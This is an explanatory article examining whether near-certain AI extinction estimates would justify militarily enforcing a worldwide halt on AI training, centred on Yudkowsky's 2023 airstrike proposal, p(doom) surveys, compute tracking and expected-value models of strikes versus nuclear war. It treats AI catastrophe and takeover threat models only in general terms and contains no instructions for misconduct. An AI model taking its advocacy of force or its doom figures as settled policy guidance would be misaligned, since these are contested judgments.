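# Whether near-certain AI doom would justify enforcing a development halt by military force

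## Catastrophe estimates, training runs and the pause debate of early 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, has warned for some twenty years that AI smarter than people could destroy humanity. In March 2023 he argued in TIME magazine that all large-scale AI training should stop worldwide, and that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban. The article started a continuing dispute over whether being nearly certain that advanced AI will kill everyone justifies using military force to stop it. Critics have attacked the belief, the plan, and the claim that the belief justifies the plan. Since 2025, security analysts with quite different motives have also written about striking data centers.

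### How likely people think a catastrophe is

A catastrophe estimate, which people in the AI industry usually call p(doom), is a person's probability that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Scribner (2026) explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

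The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sends to people who publish at the leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use the 2023 answers. Kauk (2026) took them as the human baseline in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* as late as November 2026. Respondents estimated how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. At most about one respondent in twenty answered above 70%, so near-certainty was a rare view among AI researchers in 2023.

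Those answers are now three years old, and the method has critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that a question framed this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. His objection is reasonable for low estimates, since few people asked for a percentage will write 0.01%. Framing alone seems less likely to explain answers of 50% or 70%.

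Newer surveys measure other things. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concluded that for most of them it was not extinction. People tend to answer an open question like that with whatever comes to mind first, and a researcher who answers "misinformation" can still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. In June 2026 two MIT groups published the judgments of 272 experts, who rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within about five years. But *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, published by IDM, reported that "catastrophe" there meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million people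 is roughly one in eight thousand of those alive, so these are not extinction estimates and are not comparable to Yudkowsky's.

Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more widely than those from the survey respondents. The table draws mainly on Scribner's article and a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

| Person | Position | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Scribner |
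| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% | Scribner |
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award winner | 20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | about 20% | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel and Turing laureate | 10–20% | Scribner |
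| Yann LeCun | Founder, AMI Labs | below 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Staff at the leading AI companies now publicly estimate the risk of human extinction. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at over 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

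None of these people has a method that would let others check their figure. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and his own guess varies: the list in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) has him at 50%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that the percentages lend scientific authority to claims without data. Her essay also shows how easily the numbers change when repeated. She first quotes the Anthropic researcher's figure correctly, as a chance "within the next decade", but a few lines later she gives it as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030.

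The estimates differ partly because people define catastrophe differently. Amodei's figure is his chance that things go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and it includes misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself. The estimates also differ because of what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That is a reason to discount some of the very low estimates, but a weak one, since people who study AI safety often chose the field because they were already worried about the danger.

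### What near-certainty adds

Yudkowsky's estimate also differs from the survey's because it is conditional on someone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The survey question covered the future as a whole, including futures in which nobody ever builds it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Near-certain doom therefore means a probability of catastrophe close to 100% if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

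The two kinds of estimate are related roughly like this, if one ignores other routes to disaster:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(someone builds it this way) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it this way)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI. A person with Yudkowsky's view, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% if it is built, would then report an overall estimate of about 50%. A researcher who reports the survey median of 5% would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it is built. The wording of the question therefore explains part of the gap between them, but most of it remains (10% against 99%).

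The remaining gap matters for policy because it changes how much the world would lose from a halt, meaning an indefinite worldwide stop to training more capable AI. About two thirds of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Their view implies that a halt would probably forgo cures and wealth that would have arrived safely. Yudkowsky would expect to lose almost nothing, because he thinks AI development will kill everyone unless somebody stops it.

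One can want a halt without sharing Yudkowsky's certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the institute he co-founded, but argues from a lower figure: "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." It points out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other industries over risks that are hundreds of times less likely and threaten far fewer lives. That is a good argument for a treaty. It is harder to say whether a 10% risk would also justify bombing a country that stays outside the treaty, because the bombing carries its own risk of catastrophe.

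### Why a halt could be enforced physically

Companies make an AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. People usually measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it involves. Frontier runs are too large for any ordinary computer to finish.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which was not at the frontier even then, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but in practice it reaches perhaps half of that. At that rate, one chip would need more than 300 years to train the model, and finishing in three months would take about 1,300 chips linked by fast connections. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take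 some 25,000 chips for the same three months. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen, the chips alone would cost close to $800 million. With servers and cooling, they would draw tens of megawatts, as much as a town.

A government can find the hardware for a large training run. Very few companies can manufacture the chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with monitoring of electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Software can't be tracked this way, because anyone can copy a finished model onto a drive. Advocates of a halt like to compare AI training to uranium enrichment, which also needs rare equipment in large, conspicuous plants. An airstrike is conceivable only because training depends on hardware housed in a building,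 and destroying the building would stop the run.

The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls over time, so the smallest dangerous cluster shrinks. Finding a cluster is also easier than knowing what it does. The chips that train a new model can also run an existing one for customers, and Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell the difference. A state outside the agreement would presumably refuse them entry. Anyone deciding whether to strike its data center would then have to rely on intelligence about what the chips were computing, which satellite images of the building and its power supply cannot show.

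### The six-month pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so that developers and outside experts could write shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, but the letter contained nothing about what to do if a country refused. Bengio and Musk signed, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but no leading laboratory paused.

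Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In his TIME article a week later, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and said he respected those who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long, or about thirty years. He also thought they would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Someone who believes both things would expect a six-month pause to make very little difference.

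The length of a halt affects how much enforcement it needs. Public pressure might hold a handful of companies to a promise for six months, but over decades every government and company that has not joined gets a chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. An indefinite halt therefore raises the question of force, which the 2023 letter could leave aside.

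Calls for a slowdown have since come from inside the AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a halt. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Slowing and stopping are very different policies, and support for either is little evidence of support for airstrikes.

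### Kinds of strike and kinds of attacker

Writers on war distinguish two reasons for attacking first. A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an assault the attacker believes is imminent, as when a state bombs airfields where enemy planes are fueling for a raid. A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may develop later, as when a state bombs a reactor that might one day yield material for weapons. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defense or with Security Council authorization. Many international lawyers extend self-defense to cover an attack that is about to happen, but few extend it to a danger that may be years away.

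An airstrike on a rogue data center (a large cluster of AI chips run in defiance of an international halt) would nearly always be preventive. The host country is not about to attack anyone and may sincerely expect its AI to be harmless. A high catastrophe estimate does not change this, because it measures how likely the disaster is, while the legal test is how soon it will come and whether any other means of stopping it remain. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that imminence is the wrong test for a threat that gives no warning and no second chance. That may well be right ethically, but it is an argument for changing the law, and other states could make the same argument about other threats.

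It also matters a great deal who attacks, and people on all sides of the later debate have run three cases together.

A state may act to enforce a treaty. Governments agree on limits, publish them along with the penalties, inspect one another, and use force only after milder measures fail. If the threat of force is credible, they may never need to carry it out. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a strike on a non-signatory that builds a forbidden cluster needs some other legal basis.

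A state may also act alone, deciding for itself what counts as dangerous and when to strike. It may go on training its own models afterwards. If its aim is to keep a rival from getting ahead, the strike does nothing to bring about a halt and may speed up the race.

A private person who attacks a data center or an AI worker has no legal authority and answers to no one before acting. He cannot inspect a cluster in another country or offer its government terms. Nor can he stop AI development worldwide, since companies can replace a building or an executive, and their competitors carry on in the meantime. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal concerned action by governments. Someone can support it and condemn private violence without contradiction, just as someone can support a police force and condemn vigilantes. However, the comparison with police assumes that the enforcing states have authority over the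 country they bomb, which a non-signatory would deny.

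## What the TIME article of March 2023 proposed

Yudkowsky set out his policy in three paragraphs near the end of the TIME article, after explaining why he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. He gave no figures and no treaty language. Most of the passage concerns controls on training and chips, and he spent only half a sentence on the airstrike he proposed as the response to a country that ignores them.

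### Controls on training and chips

Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium on new large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or militaries. The signatories of the six-month letter had appealed to laboratories, but his ban would also bind a defense ministry that trained models for its own use. He opposed exemptions partly for diplomatic reasons. If the United States moved first, China would need to see that the Americans weren't seeking an advantage, and it couldn't believe that if armed forces were exempt. An exemption would also defeat the ban's purpose, since he thought a superintelligence from a military laboratory would kill everyone just as surely as one from a company.

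Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers would have to keep internet text out of the training data and stop training before the system could talk or plan. He hoped biologists would find ways to enhance human intelligence during the halt, and he thought that was more likely to go well than building a very smart machine. But he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated matters.

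Governments would also shut down the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most used for AI) that already existed. This goes further than a ban on new training, because companies use the same clusters to run finished models for their customers. Yudkowsky did not say how big a cluster had to be to count as large, or whether a company could keep one just to serve customers. Taken literally, the proposal would have closed much of the AI business of 2023. In 2026 he described a milder version, which would gather the chips in a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision.

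Then there was a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use in a training run, which governments would lower over the years as training methods improved. Suppose that a given level of ability takes C₀ operations today, and that researchers halve the requirement every year. To hold AI at that level, the ceiling after t years would have to be

C(t) = C₀ / 2ᵗ

If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, after ten years it would be about a thousandth of the original. A three-month run that occupies 25,000 H100 chips today would then need about 24, or three ordinary servers. Yearly halving is only an illustration, and a ban would presumably slow the research that makes training more efficient. Still, over the thirty or so years that Yudkowsky thought safety research might need, inspectors might end up looking for hardware that fits in a closet, and air strikes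 would be no use if they couldn't find it.

Finally, he wanted governments to track every GPU sold and to make immediate multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad.

### The airstrike clause

Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence indicates a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

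Yudkowsky was describing a standing policy for states that had already agreed on a ban. No such ban existed in March 2023, so no data center could have been a target then. But his conditions were loose. The country building the cluster need not have signed anything, and building it was enough, so an attack could come before any training began. He later wrote that states should be willing to destroy such a data center "preemptively", but under the usual distinction between preemptive and preventive strikes, this one would be preventive.

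Yudkowsky repeated the proposal in slightly different words in a six-minute TED talk later that year. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he spoke of risking a shooting conflict to destroy "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country". The word "unmonitored" would allow a country that refused to join to keep a cluster for permitted uses if it admitted inspectors. He had not mentioned that possibility in TIME, and he may not have meant the two versions to differ.

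Yudkowsky defended threatening countries that had never agreed to the rules in the second of two follow-up posts on Twitter, dated March 31 and since added to copies of the TIME text. He accepted his critics' point that most international agreements, including the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the states that sign them. He wrote that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike an outsider, though he saw a precedent in Israel's 1981 airstrike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq. But he thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily had no chance: "there's extraordinary, and then there's impossible." In his view, a coalition of nuclear powers could go ahead even if a country such as Russia refused to take part.

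The threat of force is therefore meant to restrain countries that don't sign. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a single holdout could kill people in every country that did sign, so the coalition needs some way to stop it. A coalition that included the chipmakers' home countries could refuse to sell chips to a holdout instead of launching an airstrike, and tracking GPU sales would serve that purpose. Bombing becomes necessary only if the holdout has smuggled, stockpiled or learned to make enough chips, and neither pressure nor sabotage will stop it.

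### "Some risk of nuclear exchange"

The paragraph after the airstrike clause caused more confusion. In it, Yudkowsky wanted governments to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He wrote that allied nuclear states should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

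This could mean that the allies would bomb a data center with conventional weapons and accept that the country they hit could respond with nuclear ones. It could also mean that the allies would use nuclear weapons themselves, or at least threaten to. VICE took the second reading in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, reporting that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology".

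In a March 31 post, Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed a nuclear first strike. He said the strike on a data center would be conventional, and the nuclear exchange he had in mind was one "initiated by the other country". He argued that states should be willing to destroy the data center even if its host had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in response. He still supported the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons and saw no reason to give it up to ban GPU clusters.

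His original words fit this explanation better than VICE's. The only attack he had mentioned was an airstrike, and people normally speak of running a risk when the bad outcome depends partly on someone else. But he went too far in claiming that any plain reading made the meaning clear unless somebody had already lied to the reader about it. He had not written who would fire the first nuclear weapon. He had also just ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and a reader could reasonably wonder what he thought governments should do as a result.

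The AI researcher Richard Ngo explained the misreading without accusing anyone of lying in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), published the day after Yudkowsky's clarification. He contrasted how philosophers and people in policy debates interpret comparisons between bad outcomes. Philosophers can call a child's accidental death worse than an old person's murder without their colleagues thinking they recommend murder. In policy debates, people who hear that one outcome is worse than another tend to assume that the speaker would cause the second to prevent the first. Ngo pointed out that someone can think a war less bad than extinction and still refuse to start one, for instance because other people gave him the power to start it only on the understanding that he wouldn't, but a writer who wants readers to know about such limits has to state them.

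Commenters under Ngo's post disagreed about how much of this was Yudkowsky's fault. One argued that the sentence makes sense to anyone who understands deterrence and red lines, and that many readers who don't had substituted something simpler and crazier. Another replied that "run some risk" could mean many different things, and that five minutes' thought would have shown which sentences were likely to cause trouble. The second commenter has the better case, because a few extra words about retaliation would have ruled out VICE's reading.

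The clarification also made the proposal starker, because the allies would now accept a certain nuclear attack, not just the risk of nuclear war they accepted in the article. Yudkowsky imagined that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe that large training runs carried "some risk" of annihilating humanity. He argued that they would then not let Russia build a large cluster, even if they knew for certain that Russia would respond to the cluster's destruction with nuclear weapons. Their belief is much weaker than his own. A government that was sure of losing cities would want to know whether "some risk" meant 1% or 95%, and how much of that risk the strike would remove.

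Yudkowsky gives a less extreme example in his April 13, 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Diplomats would tell its government to shut the data center down or conventional weapons would destroy it. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for North Korea, and he would have the allies go ahead regardless.

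### Why he put the threat in writing

Yudkowsky had two reasons for being so open about force, one strategic and one moral.

The strategic reason is to prevent miscalculation. Suppose that Russia expects the allies to back down if it threatens nuclear retaliation, but the allies have privately decided that they must strike anyway. Russia builds its cluster, the allies bomb it, and both sides are in a war that Russia would have avoided had it known. So the allies should announce well in advance what they believe and what they will do. Yudkowsky thought this would hold even if they were wrong about the danger, since Russia's safety depends on predicting their behavior. In 2023 he wrote that a lack of such clarity was how both world wars began. In the 2026 essay he made a more careful claim, offered as "one historical view", that Hitler misread soft British diplomatic language about Poland.

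The article fell well short of this standard. A government reading it could not have known how many chips would trigger an attack, or whether it would be warned first. Nobody expects a magazine article to settle these questions, and the draft treaty that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2025 does set numerical limits. But any real threat of this kind would need such details from the start, because otherwise a country might cross the line without knowing it.

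Yudkowsky gave the moral reason in his first follow-up post, on March 30, after critics had accused him of calling for violence. He said two writers had taught him to acknowledge that "politics rests on force". George Orwell thought that totalitarian governments won support for brutal policies by describing them in vague euphemisms, which hid the harm from the people asked to approve. Robert Heinlein, the science-fiction novelist, thought it beneath a citizen's dignity to feel morally superior to the police officers and soldiers who defend the law with guns. Yudkowsky wrote that a person who breaks a law goes to jail and may get shot trying to escape, and that an effective treaty may likewise lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He thought that threatening such things is not very different morally from doing them, even if the threat works and nobody gets hurt, though he granted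 that Orwell would have cared more about how many people actually died.

Yudkowsky wrote that his frankness about the force the treaty would require should help honest opponents argue that the treaty was not worth it. He objected to the word "violence", which in ordinary speech means unlawful force. For example, he considers some housing restrictions wrong, but he argued that shooting a city councilor who enforces them would still harm society, and that the gunman would be misusing language if he claimed that the councilor had been violent first.

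The distinction between lawful and unlawful force is a good reply to anyone who confused Yudkowsky's proposal with terrorism. It is a weaker defense of the airstrike itself, because a strike on a non-signatory might not be lawful. The UN Security Council could authorize an attack on a country like North Korea, but not one on Russia, the holdout in his example, because Russia has a veto. To strike Russia, the allies would have to rely on a broad reading of the law of self-defense or break it. Many treaties also don't depend on force. States keep to most trade agreements because they want the other parties to keep to them too.

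### What he expected to happen

Yudkowsky wrote on March 31 that he did not think governments would adopt the plan and that he expected everyone to die. In the TED talk, he called the proposal "my best bad take" and told the audience he had no realistic plan.

He published it because friends had told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing about the danger, say that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He found that saner than most of what he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously, and thought such people deserved an honest account of what stopping would require. The article is therefore best read as describing what he thought governments would have to do if they came to share his beliefs and wanted to survive. It was not a recommendation to the governments of March 2023, which did not share his beliefs and had no halt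 to enforce.

### The dispute over misquotation

The airstrike clause soon circulated in shorter forms. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that Yudkowsky believed "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers" and quoted his own sentence further down. Futurism filed its report under the words "AI expert bomb datacenters" and said he wanted to shut everything down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. Yudkowsky said that other people claimed he had called outright for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters".

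He returned to the matter in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that both phrases were quotations his opponents had fabricated. The magazine had given him only one day to write the article so that it would still be topical, but he thought he had worded the airstrike clause quite carefully. He argued that even out of context, the clause plainly referred to states protecting a ban that had been working, not to "some guy with a truck bomb" who attacks one data center in his own country while all the others keep running.

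Yudkowsky is right that he never proposed using nuclear weapons on a data center. His original sentence was ambiguous, which gives VICE some excuse for reading it that way, but people who repeated that reading after March 31, 2023 did not have the same excuse if they had seen his reply.

The complaint about "bombing" is only partly justified. Anyone who attributed the phrase to Yudkowsky in quotation marks misquoted him, but the verb is fair as a paraphrase, since a state that destroys a building by airstrike has bombed it. However, "Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centers" suggests attacks by anyone on the data centers that exist now, whereas he wrote about states enforcing an international agreement against a cluster built in violation of it. Leaving out that context is careless, and in some cases may have been dishonest, but it is not necessarily lying.

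Yudkowsky's own summary of the clause is somewhat generous too. In 2026 he described the strike as something for "the last extremity of failed diplomacy". The 2023 article doesn't rule that out, since a government willing to strike can still try everything else first. But he went straight from an intelligence report to an airstrike without mentioning a warning or sanctions, so readers who concluded that he wanted governments to be quick to bomb were responding to a real omission.

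An alarmed commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, wrote that Yudkowsky was asking governments to "pre-commit to pre-emptive military strikes" against countries that allowed the construction of powerful AI, including nuclear powers. Apart from the loose use of "pre-emptive", this description is fair, since it is close to what Yudkowsky himself wrote on March 31.

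So correcting the quotation does not answer the main objection. Yudkowsky did propose that states attack a country that had never agreed to the ban, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation against their own people. When asked on Twitter how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent artificial general intelligence, he answered that enough people should survive to form a viable reproductive population, with a sustainable food supply. He later deleted the reply, worried that some would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. The reply did not support one, but it does show how many deaths he thought could be acceptable. He did not work out, in the article or the follow-ups, how large a risk of nuclear war a given reduction in the danger from AI would justify.

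## The argument from near-certain doom to military force

Yudkowsky did not set out his case for the airstrike as a formal argument. To get from his beliefs about AI to a willingness to bomb, one needs something like these premises:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will almost certainly die. (Empirical)
2. A data center outside the halt has a real chance of building it if other states leave it alone. (Empirical)
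3. Diplomacy, sanctions, a chip embargo and sabotage will not stop the project in time. (Empirical)
4. Destroying the data center would make extinction less likely, even after the host country and everyone else have reacted. (Empirical)
5. On average, the strike would save more lives than it cost, counting the chance of a nuclear war. (Empirical, once one has decided whose lives to count)
6. States may kill people in a country that has attacked nobody in order to prevent a far greater loss of life. (Moral)
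7. Governments that believe all of this may act on it even if other governments and most experts do not. (Moral)

A catastrophe estimate close to 100% supplies only the first premise. But it makes the other premises easier to accept, because someone who expects everyone to die will accept a much less effective strike and a much greater risk of war.

### A simple model

Let p be the chance of extinction if other states leave the data center alone, and s the share of that risk a strike would remove. Let w be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and L the share of humanity that such a war would kill.

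Without a strike, the expected share of humanity that dies is p. With a strike, the risk of extinction falls to p(1 − s). In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − p(1 − s), AI kills nobody, but there is still a chance w of a war that kills a share L of the population. If one counts only people now alive, and treats the war and extinction by AI as independent, the strike lowers expected deaths when

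p·s > w·L·(1 − p(1 − s))

The left side is the reduction in deaths from AI, and the right side is the expected number of deaths from war, excluding people whom AI would have killed anyway.

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows w or s. Suppose a strike carries a 20% chance of a nuclear war that kills 60% of humanity. If the strike removes 30% of the extinction risk, it lowers expected deaths when p is above about 31%. If it removes only 1%, p must be above about 93%. The table gives the smallest share of the risk that a strike must remove at different values of p, with a second column for a much safer strike.

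| Chance of extinction if left alone (p) | Smallest s if w = 20% | Smallest s if w = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no strike passes | 23% |
| 10% | no strike passes | 11% |
| 20% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.13% |
| 99% | 0.14% | 0.012% |

It is easier to see why the numbers fall so steeply if one counts survivors instead of deaths. The same condition then reads

(1 − p(1 − s))·(1 − w·L) > 1 − p

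With w = 0.2 and L = 0.6, the risk of war reduces the expected number of survivors by 12%. To offset this, the strike has to multiply humanity's chance of surviving AI by about 1.14. Someone who puts that chance at 1% needs the strike to raise it to only 1.14%, while someone who puts it at 90% would need the strike to raise it to 102%, which is impossible. A person who is nearly certain of doom expects a nuclear war to add very few deaths, because almost all its victims would have died anyway.

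However, p can be far below Yudkowsky's estimate, because it also depends on whether this data center, or anyone else, succeeds in building superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence means certain death, that the cluster has a chance c of producing it, and that there is a chance b that somebody else does so regardless. Humanity then survives with probability (1 − b)(1 − c) if nobody strikes. If a strike ends the project for good, the expected share of survivors is (1 − b)(1 − w·L). The risk from everyone else cancels out, and the strike passes when

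c > w·L

On the numbers above, even a government certain that superintelligence would bring doom can justify a strike only if it believes this particular building has more than a 12% chance of producing superintelligence. That chance, c, depends on how many chips the cluster has, what they are computing and how good the host's researchers are, so certainty about AI in general does not establish it. If a strike only delays the project, as happened with some bombed nuclear programs, c must be higher still.

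The model leaves out the people who die in the building, the chance of a long conventional war, and the benefits of AI that turns out to be safe, all of which count against a strike. Dropping the assumption of independence may favor a strike, since a large nuclear war would wreck chip factories and power grids and so delay AI. But a government that relied on this delay would have a reason to welcome the war, which seems enough to justify leaving the delay out of the model.

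### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The figure of 60% comes from research on famine. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, and most of the victims would starve far from any explosion. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die from a war between Russia and the United States, and more than 2 billion from one between India and Pakistan. Five billion is about 60% of the people alive today. The modelers calculated a share closer to 80% because they used the smaller population of 2010.

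Other modelers expect the fires to produce much less soot. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have historically tended to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) left the question open, finding that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first detonation to the failed harvest. Its committee also judged that a country at war would more likely use about half of its arsenal than the whole arsenal assumed in some earlier studies.

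This uncertainty matters less than one might expect. For a strike that removes 30% of the extinction risk, with w = 0.2 again, the break-even value of p is about 12% if a war would kill a fifth of humanity and about 39% if it would kill four fifths.

Which country hosts the data center matters more. In the famine modelers' smallest scenario, a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs leave roughly 280 million people dead or without food, about 4% of the assumed population. North Korea, the holdout in Yudkowsky's 2026 example, has about half that many bombs. With L = 0.04 and the same 20% chance of war, someone who puts p at 10% could support a strike that removed about 7% of the risk, provided no larger nuclear power joined in. The same person could not support any strike against Russia. So someone with a moderate estimate of p can support force against weak countries, but supporting it against the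 strongest ones requires either a much higher estimate or much more confidence that they won't retaliate.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Nuclear war probably would not, since it is unlikely to cause extinction directly, according to the same 2025 review. Many philosophers think this difference matters enormously. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential risk prevention as global priority* that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have "enormous expected value".

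To include future people in the model, let F be the number of them for each person alive today, if humanity survives. Let g be the chance that a nuclear war would itself end humanity or permanently prevent its recovery. One then replaces L with, roughly,

(L + g·F) / (1 + F)

As F grows, this approaches g, and the billions of deaths in the war have less and less effect on the result. Suppose g is 1%, with w = 0.2 and L = 0.6 as before. The table shows how the break-even value of p changes.

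| Whose lives count | Break-even p if s = 30% | Break-even p if s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 31% | 93% |
| Ten future people for each one now alive | 4% | 56% |
| Future people without limit | 0.7% | 17% |

Someone who gives this much weight to the future doesn't need doom to be nearly certain to justify a strike. If p is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a strike that removed 30% of the risk would be justified on this view. Most people will find that hard to accept, since it means risking billions of lives to avert something that will probably not happen. They can reject giving future people this much weight, or conclude that states should not decide such matters by expected value.

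None of this justifies a strike that makes extinction more likely. Bombing might lead other governments to hide their AI projects, put them under military control or leave the treaty, which could raise the total risk. In that case s is negative, so the left side of the inequality is below zero while the right side is at least zero. No catastrophe estimate, however high, can make the inequality hold, and counting future generations makes such a strike look worse.

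### Russell's case for threatening the Soviet Union

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell reasoned in a similar way about the atomic bomb, and his case is useful because we know what happened afterwards. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written in August as the news of Nagasaki came in, Russell (1945) expected that a war in which both sides had atomic weapons would wipe out every large city and leave small farming communities living as people did in the Dark Ages. He wanted an international authority with the sole power to make the bombs, but thought neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to one. He thought it less desirable, but possible, for the Americans to use their temporary monopoly to impose disarmament on everyone outside a close alliance with them. If that took "one or two wars", he expected them to be brief, but he feared that the Americans' respect for international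 justice would stop them from acting.

A few weeks later he was gloomier. In a letter to a friend, *BR to Gamel Brenan, 1 Sept. 1945*, he wrote that "one must expect a war between USA and USSR", which he thought would last thirty years and leave a world that needed about another five hundred years to rebuild. He added that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

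In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy and inspect every country. After the Soviet Union rejected it, Russell publicly argued that the countries that supported international control should form an alliance and tell the Soviets to join or face war. Yudkowsky later proposed a similar arrangement for data centers, with a coalition, inspections and a threat against a state that stays outside. But he had in mind the destruction of one building, not the full-scale war Russell was contemplating.

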